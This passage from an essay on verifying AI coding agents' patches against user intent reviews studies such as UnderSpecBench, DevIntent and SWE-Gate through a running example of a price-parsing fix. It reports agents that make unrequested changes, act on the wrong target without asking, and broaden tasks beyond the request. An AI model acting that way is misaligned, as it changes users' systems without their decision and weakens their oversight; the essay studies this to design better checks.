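If the candidates for the comma fix included both the agent's version and the narrower one, TiCoder could ask whether "-5" should give 5. But if every candidate accepted "-5", their results wouldn't differ and TiCoder would have less reason to ask. A simple remedy would be to add the old program to the candidates, since its result differs from a patch's wherever the patch changes the outcome. Some of the questions would then be about "1,200", and the user could answer those at once.

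The user may also give a poor answer. Someone who thinks that prices are never negative could reasonably call "-5" undefined, leaving TiCoder with no basis for preserving the old error. A better question would explain that rows with a minus sign used to go to the clerk and would now go into the catalogue as positive prices. To ask that, the agent or the tool needs information about the import job.

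Agents that are free to ask the user for clarification often don't. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* with UnderSpecBench, which has 69 families of tasks in running and deploying software, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. Within a family, the environment and the correct action stay the same, but the instruction comes in 32 versions. These differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target and how much damage a mistake could do. After each run, a script compares the environment with its earlier state to identify what the agent changed.

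The researchers tested five combinations of agent and model without requiring the agents to confirm actions. The agents asked a clarifying question in 1.7% to 44.5% of runs, depending on the combination. They changed the wrong thing or did more than the task needed in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, or 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. When the instruction identified the target uniquely, 67.9% of the runs with an action were fully correct, compared with 8.6% when the references to the target were vaguest.

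Agents asked the user questions more often as the target became less certain. Describing the action more vaguely had no consistent effect, and the possible damage made little difference. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent a specific question to ask, such as which of several branches the user meant. The request about `parse_price` names the function and the fault, so an agent would have no such question. The models were fairly small, and stronger ones may ask more. The surrounding software also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% of runs in OpenCode.

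Asking the user more questions doesn't always help. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, which Anthropic connects with approval fatigue. Many of those approvals were presumably right, so the figure doesn't measure carelessness, but it is still a reason to save the user's attention for questions whose answers could change the patch.

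### Constraints that the request leaves out

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) took 49 short programming problems with complete descriptions and removed some of the stated constraints. They gave models the shortened description and one visible test, and used hidden tests to check the removed constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the visible test 94.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 92.7%. On average per problem, 54.5% of Claude's passing solutions and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's broke a removed constraint.

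Some of these constraints were impossible to guess. One problem asks for a function that swaps the case of each letter, and the hidden constraint is that a string with no letters should be returned reversed. The hidden tests are therefore unsound for the shortened request. The percentages show how much of an intention a passing solution can miss, but they are little evidence of how well models guess ordinary wishes. They also depend on one person's judgment of each problem's intent.

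On 25 of the 47 problems where Claude could be scored, every passing Claude solution broke a hidden constraint, and so did every passing GPT-4.1 solution. On those problems, generating more solutions or asking a second company's model would not have produced one that met the user's wishes. The solutions may have broken the constraint in different ways, which could still have led a tool like TiCoder to ask the user a question. But if they all made the same choice, their agreement would have looked like confirmation that the choice was right.

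More realistic constraints come from code review, where maintainers often ask for things that the original issue doesn't mention. In one review, a contributor to Pydantic, a data validation library, had added a requested feature by changing a public format. The reviewer pointed out that this would break existing code and proposed a compatible design, which the contributor adopted. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected constraints from comments like this one and applied them to similar code in other projects. It planted a bug in each piece of code and used separate tests for the bug and the constraint.

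The result is 303 repair tasks in 75 Python projects. About half involve "error semantics", such as which error a function should raise or what its message should contain. `parse_price` would be in that category.

Four models attempted each task twice, once with only the description of the bug and once with the constraint written out as well:

| | Constraint omitted | Constraint stated |
|---|---|---|
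| Repairs that pass the tests for the bug | 706 | 644 |
| Of these, repairs that break the constraint | 346 (49.0%) | 221 (34.3%) |
| Same share for GPT-5.5, the strongest model | 45.4% | 29.5% |

Stating the constraint helped, but a third of the otherwise successful repairs still broke it. Fewer repairs fixed the bug when the constraint was stated, possibly because the task had become harder. He and colleagues kept a task only if they could construct a natural repair that fixes the bug and breaks the constraint, so such violations are probably less common in ordinary work. Each model had only one attempt per task and condition.

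Agents do even worse when they have to follow many instructions at once. *ANCHOR* (2026) tests constraints on how an agent works, including which tools it uses, the order of its steps and what it reports at the end. The best of 19 configurations satisfied every constraint 19.0% of the time. Maintainers should still write down that `parse_price` must raise an error on bad rows, but they also have to check that the patch obeys the rule.

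### An independently written specification

*SpecGuard* writes its formal specification without using the tests, so that the specification and the tests are separate readings of the task. A similar tool could write a specification without access to an agent's patch or explanation, then compare the patch with that specification.

Such translation works well if the task description is complete. On 187 competition-style problems with human-written specifications, SpecGuard's formal version was provably equivalent to the human one in 180. Real software issues are harder to translate. An auditor examined 60 cases where SpecGuard had proved that the tests of a SWE-bench task conflicted with its description, and judged the formal versions faithful to the task in 52, weak in two and spurious in six. All 60 proofs were valid, but a proof can only show that the formal statements conflict with each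 other, not that they match the English text.

SpecGuard handled missing information well in one case. A SymPy issue concerned the dimensions produced by stacking matrices, but the disputed test also checked a matrix multiplication. The generated specification described only the dimensions, so SpecGuard reported that it could not reach a conclusion. A faithful specification of the comma complaint would also give no answer for "-5".

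The generated specifications sometimes go beyond the issue description. In 51 of the 349 benchmark tasks, the disputed test concerned behaviour that the issue never specified. On these tasks, SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol reached no conclusion in 56.9% of its runs but produced a proof of conflict in 32.0%. To produce those proofs, the model must have added the unspecified behaviour to the specification, probably by inferring it from the existing code. The verdicts were right because the researchers had deliberately corrupted the tests, but the model had still gone beyond the description, as a coding agent does when it broadens a task.

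For `parse_price`, the second model might keep the error on "-5" in its specification, or classify it as part of the excessive strictness the user complained about. If the specification conflicted with the patch, the user would at least learn that there was a decision to make. Agreement would be much weaker evidence, because Claude and GPT-4.1 often missed the same constraints in the experiment by Haing and colleagues.

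### Human review

A reviewer who knows the shop can judge what the specification leaves open. The clerk can say what "-5" means, and whoever wrote the import job can say what happens to it. A reviewer can also object to a patch for reasons that nobody knows how to test. When He and colleagues collected review comments, they had to discard requests about naming and documentation, and any that were too vague to verify. Some of those requests may have mattered a great deal to the reviewers.

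But reviewers don't always agree. The maintainers in the March 2026 study turned down about a third of the human patches their projects had already merged, and the PatchDiff researchers couldn't reach a verdict on most of the patches they sampled.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. In the TiCoder study, developers working without the tool correctly judged only 40% of the AI-written code. Lahiri also reports that automated checks of a set of formal specifications found three that experts had rated incorrectly and two that were self-contradictory, all of which human reviewers had missed.

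None of these studies measured how often reviewers agree about what the user wanted when they are given the same request and the same list of behaviour changes. Agreement might be higher than these figures suggest, because "Should a supplier's credit go to the clerk?" is a much easier question than "Is this patch correct?" A reviewer who sees only the new `parse_price` has to think of the first question without help.

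### What a check of intent needs

Each of these sources can be wrong or incomplete, and a check that relies on just one will miss some changes. To decide whether the patch to `parse_price` does what the shop wants, a check needs the following:

1. **A record of intent that the agent's reading did not shape.** This can include the user's original message, project conventions and earlier review comments. If the check has only the agent's title, "Make price parsing lenient", it will accept all four unrequested changes as intended.

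2. **A frame condition.** The record says nothing about "-5", so the check needs a default for behaviour that the user didn't mention. Without one, it can report that "-5" now gives 5 but has no reason to object. A change contract or Kiro's preservation property would serve, provided that the user approves the exceptions.

3. **A search for behavioural differences.** A project may have a perfectly clear rule that everything except commas must stay the same. Unless someone runs both versions on a string such as "-5", nobody finds out that the patch breaks the rule.

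4. **Disclosure of the agent's assumptions.** Comparing two versions can't reveal a mistaken decision to leave something alone. Both the old function and the narrower fix raise an error on an Indian supplier's "12,00,000", so a comparison finds no difference, but the user may have wanted that price to work too. A note saying "I assumed that commas separate groups of three digits" would give the user a chance to say so.

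5. **Someone with authority to decide the cases left open.** The request doesn't settle whether the new function should accept "-1,200". If nobody at the shop decides, then whoever writes the code or the test decides by default.

Having an agent list its assumptions can't replace the search, because it may not notice all of them. But even a partial list helps with domain knowledge. Easterbrook recommends writing such facts down so that developers have a record of what they relied on. For example, "A blank price means that the product is free" would look odd in a list of assumptions, even though the code that implements it looks like a harmless precaution.

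A tool would also have to group the differences before showing them. The agent's patch changes the outcome for infinitely many strings, but four questions cover most of the harmful changes: how to handle minus signs, stray letters, blank fields and prices in the German format. The user might answer one and pass the others to the clerk. Each answer extends the specification to more inputs, and an ordinary test can then enforce it.

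For many changes this would be too much work. Easterbrook points out that perfecting a specification may not be worth the effort, and that the right amount depends on the system. A developer who asks for a script to rename some holiday photos probably doesn't need all five parts. They are more worthwhile for a function that sets prices for a whole catalogue, especially if other programs rely on its errors.

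### When users decide only after seeing the result

The user was thinking about commas and may have had no intent about "-5". Easterbrook observes that a user who sees an early prototype will usually think of many new things she would like it to do. He concludes that developers can rarely separate a problem from its solution completely, though trying to is useful. If he is right, a check can't compare the patch with a complete intent that existed beforehand.

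This is often true, and it limits what the record of intent can contain. The original request still matters because it shows which decisions the user had made and which the agent made for her. But the check then has to help her decide as well as find out what she wanted. In the shop's case, it could show her the old and new results for "-5", explain where each row would go, and ask which she prefers.

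She might prefer the new result, as users presumably would with the coincidental bug fixes that Testora found. She might also not care, in which case the specification should permit either result. But she needs to see the old behaviour when she makes the choice. If she sees only a working import and an empty queue, she has no reason to think about supplier credits, so her satisfaction is not evidence of what she wants done with them.

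Showing her the agent's result first may also influence her answer. She would probably be more inclined to approve the change if the message read "`parse_price` now handles negative prices too" than if it read "supplier credits no longer reach the clerk", though both describe the same change. A neutral message would give the input, the two outcomes and what the import job does with each. It should leave out the agent's reasons until she has answered, because they come from the interpretation she is supposed to be checking.

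If she changes her mind again next month because a supplier sends something new, the team can amend the record with the date and the name of the person who decided. An agent that later works on `parse_price` can then look up the decision about "-5" instead of guessing.
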